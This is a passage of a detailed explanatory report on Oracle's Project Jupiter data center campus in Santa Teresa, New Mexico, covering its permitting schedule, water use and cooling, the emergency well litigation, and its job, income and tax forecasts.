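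The public also has an interest in a quick decision. Shepherd was right that residents deserve an answer, and thousands of construction jobs depend on the project. A hearing that lasts for years can defeat a project without anyone showing that it breaks a rule.

But the events of October support the opponents on this schedule. A September hearing would have considered a plant with no cap on its output. A month later the developers proposed a cap, which Oracle said was a response to questions from the department and the public. The slower process therefore produced a stricter proposal, which is a large part of what public participation is for. A rushed permit could also have delayed the developers longer if a court had sent the case back for another hearing.

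### The claim of $325 million a month

At the July 27 conference, Bradfute said that Yucca Growth Infrastructure stood to lose $325 million a month starting in November. Bradfute also said that the state might lose the project entirely, adding, "I'm not blowing smoke as I state that."

It is unclear what the figure includes. The claimed loss equals $3.9 billion a year, or nearly 19 percent of the $21 billion that the banks and Blue Owl have put into the campus. At an illustrative rate of 6 percent, interest on the full bank loan would be $90 million a month. Blue Owl's return during construction is about $23 million a month. Together they total $113 million a month, roughly a third of the claimed loss. Idle contractors, equipment in storage and penalties for late delivery could account for some of the rest.

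The developers would not necessarily bear all of these costs either, because Oracle is responsible for the cost of the debt and pays rent during construction. Oracle's lost revenue could be much larger than $325 million a month once the campus is due to open, but it was planning for a 2028 opening. It would lose that revenue because of a delay in November 2026 only if the developers can't make up the time.

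The number is probably an estimate by a lawyer arguing for an earlier date, perhaps with other companies' costs included. It is also hard to take at face value because the developers asked for more delay in November, when the losses were supposed to begin. They may have decided that an unfinished application was an even bigger risk, but a company losing more than $10 million a day would normally be very reluctant to ask for more delay.

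The threat to leave looks even weaker. Bradfute warned that the project would start to abandon job opportunities in New Mexico, but the construction workforce more than doubled between the end of June and mid-October. To leave, the project would have had to give up partly finished buildings and find another site with power.

Nanasi replied that the developers had picked their own technology and timetable, and had decided to start building without important government approvals. The dates support this, since construction began in September 2025, before the developers had applied for the turbine permits. Starting early was legal and may have been sensible, because the buildings take longer to put up than Bloom's ready-made fuel cell units take to install. But it was a commercial risk, and the cost of that risk is a poor reason to give the public less time.

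Starting early also puts pressure on the state, because refusing a permit is much harder when four large buildings need electricity than when there is only an application. Locke made a similar point about the power plant, saying "once this thing is built, it's really impossible to undo it."

### Would a federal permitting bill help?

Congress is considering a permitting bill called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. In October, the climate and energy news site Heatmap used Project Jupiter as a test of whether the bill would help large data centers or be irrelevant to them.

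It would probably change little for the air permit. The Environment Department decides under New Mexico law, and the disputes over the hearing date, the hearing officer and the 90-day extension are all about state procedure. Congress could change the federal air pollution rules that states enforce, but states can generally keep stricter rules.

A federal bill could affect the gas pipeline more. Torrez objects that federal regulators studied the pipeline without the data center it would supply. If Congress narrowed what agencies have to study, or made their studies harder to challenge in court, his objection would be much weaker. The developers might then get their gas sooner, but they would still need New Mexico's permission to build the fuel cells that use it.

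## How much water will the campus use?

If Oracle's figures are right, the finished campus will use about 7.5 million gallons of water a year, roughly as much as 75 American households. Nearly all of it will be drinking water for kitchens and restrooms, because the cooling system reuses its own water. Construction takes far more water. By late August 2026, one new well supplying the building site had pumped more than 100 million gallons. The county's cap applies only to drinking water, so it does not limit how much the campus takes from wells.

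### How the cooling works

Data centers that use a lot of water usually cool their computers by evaporation:

1. Water carries heat from the building to a cooling tower outside.
2. Fans blow air through the warm water. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest.
3. The cooled water returns to the building to collect more heat.
4. Minerals from the evaporated water stay behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the salty water and adds fresh water.

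Under the limit on the fuel cells that Oracle proposed in October, the campus could run about 1,200 MW of computers. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling those computers entirely by evaporation would take roughly 11 million gallons a day.

Project Jupiter will have a closed loop instead, which Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter Water Facts*, compared to a very large air conditioner. This kind of system generally works as follows:

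1. Pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, where it picks up heat.
2. The warm liquid flows through sealed pipes to cooling equipment.
3. Fans blow outside air over the equipment, and the heat passes through metal into the air.
4. The cooled liquid flows back to the chips.

The liquid never touches the air, so it can't evaporate. After the first fill, the operator only has to replace what leaks out or what workers drain during maintenance.

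A closed loop saves water but usually needs more electricity, which at this site means using more gas. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, especially in a dry climate, but fans alone cannot. On hot days the operator may have to run chillers, which use electricity to pump heat outdoors. The chillers don't have to run all the time because chips can tolerate fairly warm liquid. If the extra electricity came to 10 percent of what the computers use, it would be 120 MW, and the fuel cells would emit about 430,000 more tons of carbon dioxide a year to supply it. The 10 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for this site.

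### What the county agreement limits

The leases that commissioners voted on in September 2025 limited the facilities to an average of 20,000 gallons of water a day, with a cap of 60,000. The table uses Oracle's figure of 100,000 gallons a year for an average household.

| | Average | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gallons a day | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Gallons a year | 7.3 million | 21.9 million |
| Acre-feet a year | 22 | 67 |
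| Households | 73 | 219 |

An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. The campus could not lawfully use 21.9 million gallons of drinking water in a year, because that is three times the permitted average.

These are small amounts for a data center. Meta's site at Los Lunas uses an average of 213 acre-feet a year (about 190,000 gallons a day), mostly for cooling, according to *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation by the general counsel of the Office of the State Engineer, which regulates water rights. KVIA compared Project Jupiter with the Los Lunas site's cap of 3 million gallons a day rather than its average use, which greatly exaggerates the difference.

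The final agreement limits only "potable" water, meaning water that is safe to drink, and leaves other water use unlimited. Haussamen (2026) found that the word "potable" was not in the version commissioners approved. It appeared during the weeks when Schaljo-Hernandez was settling the wording in private. In December, Schaljo-Hernandez and Sanchez were still insisting that the limit covered the whole campus, including the power plants, so they may not have realized how much the word changed.

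Oracle reads the limit of 20,000 gallons a day as covering drinking water for offices. That amount is plausible for offices, since it would be about 13 gallons a day for each of 1,500 workers. But in April 2026 the developers were still promising on their website to keep all "daily operational water use" to 20,000 gallons. Residents were right to read that as a limit on all water, because the promise did not include the word "potable".

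### What the daily figure leaves out

Oracle plans to use well water from a nearby sod farm for everything except offices. None of it counts toward the cap.

| Use | Gallons | Acre-feet |
|---|---|---|
| First fill of the four data centers | 10 million, once | 31 |
| First fill of the fuel cell system | 960,000, once | 3 |
| Topping up the data centers | Up to 4,000 a year | 0.01 |
| Maintaining the fuel cells | 167,000 a year | 0.5 |
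| Pumped from the new well, April to August 20, 2026 | More than 103 million | 316 |

Robin (2026) says in *The Facts About Project Jupiter's Water Usage* that the first fill would be spread over two to three years. Even if Oracle had to refill all four buildings every five years, the average would be only 2 million gallons a year. Oracle also has to treat the well water before using it. Treatment usually leaves some salty waste, so the wells would have to pump somewhat more than the table shows.

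The agreement's average and cap cover the "full data center campus buildout", so they should not rise as each building opens. Oracle's figures cover the same four buildings and do not include any later expansion.

The biggest omission used to be the water for the power plant. In April 2026, the Office of the State Engineer said the two gas turbine plants would need nearly a million gallons a day, or about 1,100 acre-feet a year. This figure came from an informal conversation between Chakeres and an attorney for the project, and the developers never confirmed or denied it. Oracle did confirm that the turbine plants would use sod-farm water, partly for emission controls. The developers had not told the public this before the county's vote. In May, Haussamen (2026) reported that the developers had recommitted to low water use after switching to fuel cells.

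Oracle now often compares the campus's water use to that of nine households. Pitcock (2026), in *Project Jupiter’s Water Use*, calculated this figure by adding the first fills to 15 years of maintenance, for a total of 13.5 million gallons, or 900,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, but the total excludes water for the offices and construction. Fifteen years of office use at the permitted average would add 109.5 million gallons. Including the 103 million gallons from the new well would bring the total to about 226 million, as much as 150 households use in the same period.

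The meter measures everything the well pumps, so some of the 103 million gallons may have gone to the sod farm rather than the building site. But the site may also have used water from the farm's other wells, and construction has continued since August. To argue that the campus needs little water, Robin wrote that a desert golf course uses 120 million to 200 million gallons a year. The new well pumped nearly the low end of that range in less than five months.

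### Where the water comes from

The drinking water will come from the Camino Real Regional Utility Authority, which serves Santa Teresa and Sunland Park. The developers agreed to pay to extend its water and sewer lines to the site, according to Haussamen.

The well water comes from Santa Teresa Capital, the company that owns the sod farm. Fortune (2026) reported that the developers had bought the farm's water rights, but Oracle says it is buying water under contract from the company that holds them. Bowling (2026), in *US Rep. Stansbury voices concerns about New Mexico water use*, reports that 2,400 acre-feet a year is available. That is about 2.1 million gallons a day, more than 100 times the average in the county agreement.

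State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson told WNYC that the project was putting an existing water right to a new use and would not take water from farmers. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity replied that the farm had not been using its full allotment, and asked whether the rest was "just water on paper". Oracle says total pumping, including its own share, remains below historic levels.

All of these statements can be true. If the farm pumped heavily years ago and much less recently, selling water to the project could increase pumping without exceeding the water right or the historic level. How the water is used also matters, because some irrigation water soaks back into the ground, while water that trucks spray on a building site mostly evaporates.

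"Non-potable" also sounds more reassuring than it should. Well water that people can't drink untreated can still be useful to farmers, and pumping it can lower the water table. Oracle is right that its cooling system won't use public drinking water, but the campus will still use the region's groundwater.

### Drought and arsenic

The lower Rio Grande is dry sand for most of the year. Eusebio Ingol Blanco, a water engineer at New Mexico State University, told WNYC that the river is the main source of new water for the area's aquifer and that groundwater levels are falling by more than one or two feet a year. Eddie Estrada, who grows pecans six miles from the campus, has lost many of his 28 trees and keeps having to deepen his well.

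New Mexico also has to cut its water use under a legal settlement. Texas sued because groundwater pumping in New Mexico reduced the river water Texas was owed, and the US Supreme Court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to NGWA's *U.S. Supreme Court approves Rio Grande Compact settlement* (2026). New Mexico must buy out and retire more than 18,000 acre-feet of water rights, which means taking 9,200 acres of farmland out of irrigation over the next decade. Micaela Lara Cadena objects that the state is retiring farms while giving water to a data center.

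Cadena's objection was strongest against the turbine plan, which would have used 1,100 acre-feet a year. With fuel cells, the campus should need about 23 acre-feet a year, or roughly 20,000 gallons a day, including the offices. That would water about 80 mature pecan trees at the height of summer, based on a New Mexico State University figure that Haussamen cited. Edward Ogaz, the chile grower, worries about his own supply but does not expect the campus to affect neighboring farms.

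The arsenic problem also makes people angry because residents who couldn't trust their tap water were being asked to welcome a large new customer of the same utility. Arsenic occurs naturally in the local groundwater and can cause cancer in people who drink it for years. *Project Jupiter and the El Paso Data-Center Cluster*, a report by Celaya Solutions, states that federal inspectors in 2025 found three of the four local arsenic treatment plants out of operation. The report is a secondhand account, but the utility's failure to provide safe water is not in dispute. The report also states that, according to opponents' court filings, the developers never analyzed whether the utility could serve both residents and the campus.

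### The petition over the emergency well

On October 21, 2025, Gilbert Mesa of Santa Teresa Capital asked the state to approve an emergency well. Some of the company's wells were failing, and Mesa wrote that the remaining two could not supply both the sod farm and a "large-scale industrial project". He added that construction delays would cause the project serious economic loss. The state engineer approved the well two days later, without public notice or a hearing. Haussamen (2026) reported that the approval drew 32 letters of protest.

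On August 20, 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity asked the state Supreme Court to declare the approval illegal and stop the water from going to Project Jupiter until the state held a public hearing, according to the center's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026).

Attorney General Raúl Torrez supported the petition. The Candle's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Files Responses Backing Emergency Petitions* (2026) reprints his office's summary of the argument. New Mexico allows an emergency well without a hearing only when waiting would cause crop loss or serious economic loss to an existing use. Torrez argued that this exception does not let the state engineer approve a new purpose and place for the water, and that the engineer's office had rejected similar claims of economic loss before. The Center filed its protest on January 9 and still had no hearing date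 almost eight months later.

Mesa's letter helps Torrez, because a new construction project would have borne much of the loss it described. The state's best reply is that construction was not a new use. Anderson wrote to US Representative Melanie Stansbury that the failed well had for years supplied construction projects as well as the farm. Chakeres also told Bowling the wait for a hearing was normal, because his staff had to contact more than 30 protesters individually.

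The court temporarily stopped use of the well in August but rejected the petition in September. Kinsey (2026) reported in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* that the site had regained access to the groundwater. The protest hearing still had no date in early September.

On November 19, the Center for Biological Diversity sued the state engineer's office in Santa Fe County District Court, again asking for a pause in water use until the state follows the required process. Its announcement, *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026), refers to "hundreds of millions of gallons" for construction. The opponents have a serious legal argument, but the builders may have used most of the water they need before anyone rules on whether the state should have approved its use.

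### The $50 million for water systems

The developers' $50 million is for repairing and improving public water and wastewater systems, not for supplying the campus. Pitcock wrote on August 11, 2026, that the project had paid about 80 percent, or $40 million, and expected to pay the rest that month.

The amount is consistent with the money coming from the developers' tax refund. In the state's example, the refund is about 43 percent of the tax on construction. Oracle's *Project Jupiter to Provide Environmental Data to the Public* (2026) put state and local tax revenue from the project at nearly $100 million by September, which would imply a refund of around $43 million.

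Pitcock's figure covers what the project has paid in, not what the county has spent on pipes or treatment plants. Those take years to design and build, so residents with arsenic in their water are unlikely to get quick relief. The money could still help local people's water more than the campus's small daily use harms it.

Oracle is also paying for a program with the company Arable to help farmers irrigate more precisely, and expects it to save 21 million gallons a year. That is nearly three times what the finished campus should use, but the program would need about five years to save as much water as the new well had pumped by August. The savings could also be far from Santa Teresa, because the Rio Grande watershed stretches from Colorado to the Gulf coast.

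### How would anyone know if the campus used too much?

The cap on drinking water should be fairly easy to check. The utility can meter what it delivers, and any day above 60,000 gallons would be a breach. A breach of the 20,000-gallon average would be easier to dispute, because the clause does not specify the averaging period.

Well water is harder to monitor. State meter readings show how much each well pumps, but the same wells irrigate the sod farm, so the county would need readings from a meter on the pipe to the campus to measure the campus's share. Oracle has promised a public dashboard of the data center's water use, assessments by outside experts twice a year, and the same data for a county monitoring committee. All of this starts after the data centers open, so it won't show how much water construction used.

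Even then, heavy use of well water might not break the county agreement. Oracle could use many times its estimate of 168,000 gallons a year without using any more drinking water. Opponents have good reason to worry about this, because the developers planned to run the turbine plants on well water without telling the public. The low estimate is still credible, since neither a closed loop nor Bloom's fuel cells need much water to operate.

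Susana Chaparro has repeatedly asked for a limit on non-potable water in the county's agreements. Oracle could easily accept one. A limit of a million gallons a year after the first fill would be about six times what Oracle expects to need and less than 0.2 percent of the sod farm's water right.

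## Has the project brought the promised jobs and income?

Project Jupiter has brought more construction work than the developers promised, but no permanent jobs yet. About 4,400 people were building the campus in mid-October 2026, compared with a forecast of 2,500. About one in seven of the workers came from Doña Ana County. Oracle expects to start hiring permanent staff in 2027, and its figures for the eventual total range from 800 to more than 1,500.

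### How the forecasts changed

| Date | Where the forecast appeared | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Developers' bond application | 2,500 | 800 |
| September 2025 | County agreements | No target | 750 full-time, 50 part-time |
| September 23, 2025 | Oracle's fact sheet | More than 2,500 | More than 1,500 on site |
| January 2026 | Oracle's public post | About 4,000 | Up to 1,500, on site or in the county |
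| March 2026 | Oracle's court filing | At least 2,500 | At least 800 |
| July 2026 | Oracle's press release | More than 7,000 | 1,500 "project-supported" |

An Oracle spokesperson told the Albuquerque Journal that the January forecast was higher because AI data centers need a much larger team to run their electrical, mechanical and computer systems. That may be true, but Oracle's fact sheet had already given the higher number in September, so both forecasts existed from the start. The developers may have left out some of the people Oracle itself planned to hire.

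The court filing came in one of the lawsuits over the county's closed meeting. Kacey Hovden, the attorney leading that case for the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, told Bowling that "the numbers change month to month." A company has good reason to be cautious in court, so Oracle was probably sure of 800 and hoping for 1,500.

Oracle's wording also became looser, since a "project-supported" job could belong to someone at a supplier in Las Cruces who never visits the campus. At the end of July, *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) more directly forecast about 1,500 long-term jobs, compared with the 775 "required" by the bond agreements. The 775 matches 750 full-time jobs plus 50 part-time jobs counted as half each. The leases described the target as an intention, so Pitcock's use of "required" could help the county if it ever has to argue that the number is binding.

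Large operating data centers typically have between several dozen and a few hundred permanent workers each. The lower forecast of 750 jobs across four buildings would be about 190 per building, which is ordinary for their size. The higher forecast would be 375 per building, which is a lot, but it is more plausible if it includes security guards, outside contractors and the crews who will replace worn-out fuel cells.

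The jobs should pay well for the area. *County releases Project Jupiter job, economic details* (2025) reports that the application forecast 700 data center jobs with a payroll of $69.3 million, or $99,000 each, and 100 jobs at the power plant. The developers gave residents a lower figure in Stack Infrastructure's *Project Jupiter Economic Impact* (2025), which puts the payroll for all 800 jobs at more than $55 million, or about $69,000 each.

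### What the economic studies measured

Economists at New Mexico State University's Arrowhead Center and Center for Border Economic Development studied the project's expected statewide effects. *Economic Impact of Project Jupiter on New Mexico, 2026-2029* describes their analysis, which covers construction from 2026 to 2028, with the power plant and data centers starting up in 2027 and reaching full scale in 2028. Arrowhead Center's description does not name a sponsor or a model, and it gives no totals for jobs or income.

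The university's economists took their inputs from the developers' bond application, so their study shows what would follow if the developers' projections are right but doesn't test those projections. The application was also incomplete. It listed an estimated $125 million a year in power plant spending with local contractors, but only "TBD" for the data centers. The 2027 start date now looks too early.

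Oracle's most quoted figures, $384 million a year during construction and $113 million a year in operation, come from a consultant for the developers. The consultant used IMPLAN, a common model of regional economies, which starts with a project's spending and estimates how much of it reaches local businesses. The model then uses multipliers to estimate how much those businesses and their workers spend in turn. The consultant expected another $196.7 million a year from these knock-on effects once the campus was running.

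All of these amounts are economic output, which is the value of everything businesses sell, before subtracting what they paid for supplies. If a Las Cruces contractor charges $1 million for a cooling pipe and spends $600,000 of that on steel from Texas, its output is $1 million, but at most $400,000 is income for people in the county. The developers estimate that the permanent payroll would be $55 million, about half of the $113 million, and some of the people earning it will live in El Paso.

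The consultant's operating figures are for "the initial data center", while Oracle applies the $113 million to the whole project. Oracle also did not change either output figure between January and July 2026, although its construction forecast rose from about 4,000 jobs to more than 7,000. The figures are therefore probably too old to be a good guide to the project Oracle now plans.

A week before the county's vote, the state published its own forecast, the New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Fiscal Impact Analysis and Economic Impact of the Expansion of Project Jupiter* (2025). It also relied on the company's estimates, but used RIMS II, a federal set of multipliers. It forecast 750 direct jobs and another 895 at suppliers and other local businesses. State and local governments would gain $641 million over ten years, after paying for extra public services.

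The department's annual figures put almost 90 percent of the state's ten-year gain in the first four years. The state would gain $110 million in the second year, but only about $5.7 million a year from the fifth year on, when construction is over. The county would gain more in the long run, about $24.5 million a year.

Some of the study is hard to take seriously. It puts total economic impact at $96.8 billion over ten years, an average of $9.7 billion a year, which is about 25 times the consultant's yearly figure for construction. Most spending on a campus like this goes to computers made elsewhere, so very little of that could stay in New Mexico. The study calculates a return of 313,837 percent on the state's incentives. The department assumed that only 38 people would move to the state for the 750 jobs, and it put the county's net gain at $333 million in one table and $376 million in another.

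Pitcock attributed the estimate of over $600 million in gross receipts tax to a study by this department, but the total for that tax in the study is $422 million. In July, Oracle broke its $600 million figure down into about $400 million for the state and $200 million for the county, which closely matches the state's example of $17 billion in construction.

Oracle's claim of $4.7 billion in "long-term economic impact" is much weaker. About $3.1 billion of it is economic output, which Oracle added to taxes and other payments as if they were the same kind of money. It counted 17 years of operation but 30 years of payments to the county, and did not subtract the taxes the project avoids. Oracle also expected the campus, once operating, to bring the state more than $30 million a year in gross receipts tax. The state's study had forecast less than a fifth of that from all taxes combined.

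The same press release credits the project with "nearly $80 million in tax revenue" so far. The taxes it lists add up to $39.9 million, so the rest appears to be the $40 million the developers had paid toward local water systems. Oracle's later figure of nearly $100 million may include the water money too.

### Who has the construction jobs

The table combines Oracle's counts from four dates. The September total comes from Oracle's statement that the workforce had grown 34 percent since July.

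| 2026 | Workers on site | From New Mexico | From Doña Ana County |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 2,105 | 404 (19%) | 189 (9%) |
| Late July | 2,700 | Nearly 700 (26%) | 300 (11%) |
| Early September | About 3,600 | 988 (27%) | 466 (13%) |
| October | About 4,400 | 1,230 (28%) | 630 (14%) |

The June count is a minimum because Oracle could not match about 1,600 of the workers to a ZIP code, according to an email it sent the county that Searchlight New Mexico obtained. Some of the increase in July may therefore come from better record-keeping rather than new hiring. The October figures may include people who had already left, because Oracle said they covered New Mexicans the project "has employed".

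Even so, the local share has probably grown, and 630 jobs are significant in a poor county. One concrete worker told Searchlight New Mexico that he earned in the upper $30s an hour and worked 50 to 60 hours a week. If all 630 county residents earned $38 an hour for 50 hours a week, together they would make about $60 million a year. That is more than the developers' minimum for the entire permanent payroll, but only about a sixth of the $384 million in yearly output.

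Much of the other pay goes to Texas. The concrete worker's employer had moved him from Houston, and he said he had not worked alongside a single New Mexican. Another worker, from Phoenix, was living in an El Paso apartment complex full of construction workers. El Paso is the nearest big city, so this would have happened no matter how hard Oracle tried to hire locally. New Mexico can still tax the wages Texans earn at Santa Teresa, but workers will spend most of their rent and grocery money in Texas.

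Many of the jobs are also short. By the end of June, 5,969 people had worked on the campus at some point, almost three times the number then on site, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *New Project Jupiter report doesn't say if company hiring Doña Ana County*. The figures come from the project's first annual report to the county, which listed no permanent jobs. The buildings are unfinished and the 750 jobs aren't due until three years after opening, so this is not a failure. It is more reasonable to criticize the report for omitting where workers lived, because the county had made local hiring a condition of the bonds.

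KRWG's *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter* describes a more detailed update that Mahesh Thiagarajan of Oracle gave commissioners on September 8. Besides the new job counts, he announced that Oracle was seeking proposals for 2 GW of new carbon-free power and would give up to $1 million for carbon capture research in New Mexico. Commissioner Susie Kimble was not persuaded and said, "You're here every day that you come trying to tell us trust me."

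### Contracts and training money

By the end of September, Oracle had awarded $994 million in contracts to 30 New Mexico firms for work such as plumbing, insulation and air conditioning. Lopez (2026), in *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*, reported that the firms had received just over $160 million of that. The contracts are worth about 6 percent of the $17 billion in construction that the state used as its example. They average $33 million per firm, which is a lot for a local contractor, though the firms will pass some of the money on to suppliers and workers in other states.

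New Mexico is also helping to pay some of the permanent staff. Economic Development New Mexico's *$12 million approved to support more than 440 jobs this quarter* (2026) lists the quarter's largest award as $3,056,745 to STACK for 95 trainees, whose wages average $48 an hour, or almost $100,000 a year. The program reimburses employers for part of a trainee's wages for up to six months, and STACK's award comes to about $32,000 per trainee. A food-processing company in neighboring Sunland Park received about $5,400 per trainee, with wages averaging $16 an hour.

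D'Ammassa (2026), in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa*, asked whether local residents were getting the jobs. The training program requires trainees to have lived in New Mexico for at least a year, but they do not have to come from Doña Ana County.

Local training is still small. STACK's data center academy had 23 participants in August, 11 of whom lived in the county. The county is working with Doña Ana Community College on courses for the 750 permanent jobs. Oracle plans to launch a paid 12-week course for data center technicians in 2027, with no degree required. The course is probably the most useful thing Oracle could offer local people, since few of them will have worked in a data center.

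### The property tax forgone per job

The county and other local bodies give up about $229 million a year in property tax on $21 billion of real estate, after subtracting the developers' payments. The total rises to about $395 million when it includes $29 billion of computers, taxed on half their cost.

| Property tax forgone per permanent job | 750 jobs | 1,500 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate only, each year | $305,000 | $153,000 |
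| Real estate only, over 30 years | $9.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Real estate and computers, each year | $527,000 | $263,000 |

Even under Oracle's higher job forecast, the tax forgone on the real estate per permanent job is more than that job's salary. Under the lower forecast, it is at least three times the salary. Including the sales tax breaks would more than double the thirty-year figures.

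These figures assume that the developers would have built at Santa Teresa and paid full tax without the exemption, that all the jobs last thirty years, and that building values and tax rates stay at present levels. They also leave out construction jobs and work at local suppliers. Still, they show that jobs alone are a poor reason for an exemption this large. The case for it depends mostly on the tax and other payments the county would not otherwise have received.

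The Economic Development Department calculated a far lower cost of $41,099 per job. It counted $30.8 million in state incentives but entered zero for county incentives and the refund of construction taxes, which account for nearly all of the deal's cost.

Counting indirect jobs would lower the cost per job, but estimates vary widely. *County releases Project Jupiter job, economic details* used multipliers from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group, to estimate that 800 permanent jobs would create almost 5,000 indirect ones. The state estimated that 750 permanent jobs would create 895 indirect ones. The state's estimate is more believable because the institute's multipliers are for broad industries, and a data center buys much of what it needs from far away.

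### Supporters

Construction unions have been the project's most visible supporters. Uriel Apodaca, a union field representative, told Salas in *Chaos erupts at county meeting* that members came to the July meeting to make sure they had jobs on the project. In September, Bonnie Hidalgo, who works for the general contractor along with her husband, told commissioners that the project had "brought my husband home". Construction workers often have to travel for months at a time, so a large job nearby benefits their families beyond the wages.

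Business groups see the campus as a way to attract other employers. One group told the state that five construction suppliers had recently moved to Santa Teresa because of the project and filled more than 500,000 square feet of empty industrial space. Commission chair Manuel Sanchez has emphasized that county residents get preference in hiring. In fall 2025, Silva and two other Democratic state representatives, Nathan Small and Joanne Ferrary, wrote in support of the project but wanted the companies to keep their promises on training and services.

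### Critics

Silva, who had helped negotiate over the project and had wanted it to succeed, has since turned against it. In August 2026 she cited Oracle's "dishonesty and broken promises" and said she was prepared for the state and county to make things as difficult as possible for the company. Micaela Lara Cadena, another state representative, called the annual report "eight pages of propaganda".

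Other critics think the county was an easy target. At an August meeting, a speaker named Cervantes called the project "predatory" and suggested that officials would quickly have stopped it in Santa Fe or Albuquerque, according to KANW's *Doña Ana County residents criticize local, state officials for advancing Project Jupiter* (2026). Earlier in the summer, protesters dressed as clowns for a commission meeting, saying the county was treating the project as a joke, according to KRWG's *Community members clowned around at the Doña Ana County Commission meeting* (2026).

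The July meeting with Oracle was angrier. Commissioners limited public comment to 30 people, most of whom spoke in favor of the project. Searchlight New Mexico's *Demonstrators arrested, jobs promised at rowdy Project Jupiter meeting* reported that protesters then moved to the front of the room chanting "Let us speak", and that police arrested three people during the evening. Thiagarajan promised 7,000 jobs at the peak of construction, but warned that he would have to stop work if the campus got neither an air permit nor grid power.

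Commissioners had waited 11 months for that meeting. In June, the companies had held an open house and career fair in Sunland Park instead of the public question session residents wanted, according to KRWG's *Project Jupiter open house attracted supporters, concerned community members and protesters* (2026). People can ask detailed questions at an open house, but nobody else hears the answers. By October, commissioners who had voted for the project were complaining too. Salas (2026) reported in *Doña Ana County commissioners challenge Oracle representatives during Project Jupiter presentation* that Oracle's last-minute announcements had caused concern at its third update.

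### Oracle's advertising campaign

In May 2026, Oracle (2026) announced several months of advertising in English and Spanish on television, radio and social media to promote the project's jobs, fuel cells and money for water systems. It later added door-to-door visits. Residents also received mailers from an anonymous campaign called Elevate New Mexico, which promised "thousands of high-paying careers". Thousands of people have worked on the campus, but Oracle's highest forecast is that about 1,500 jobs will remain after construction ends.

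It is hard to tell whether the advertising has worked. The developers claimed in September 2025 that 83 percent of residents who answered their calls favored the project, but they had not yet applied for any air permit, and Oracle had not yet confirmed that it was the tenant. Meeting attendance is also a poor guide, because both employees in safety vests and committed opponents have filled the seats.
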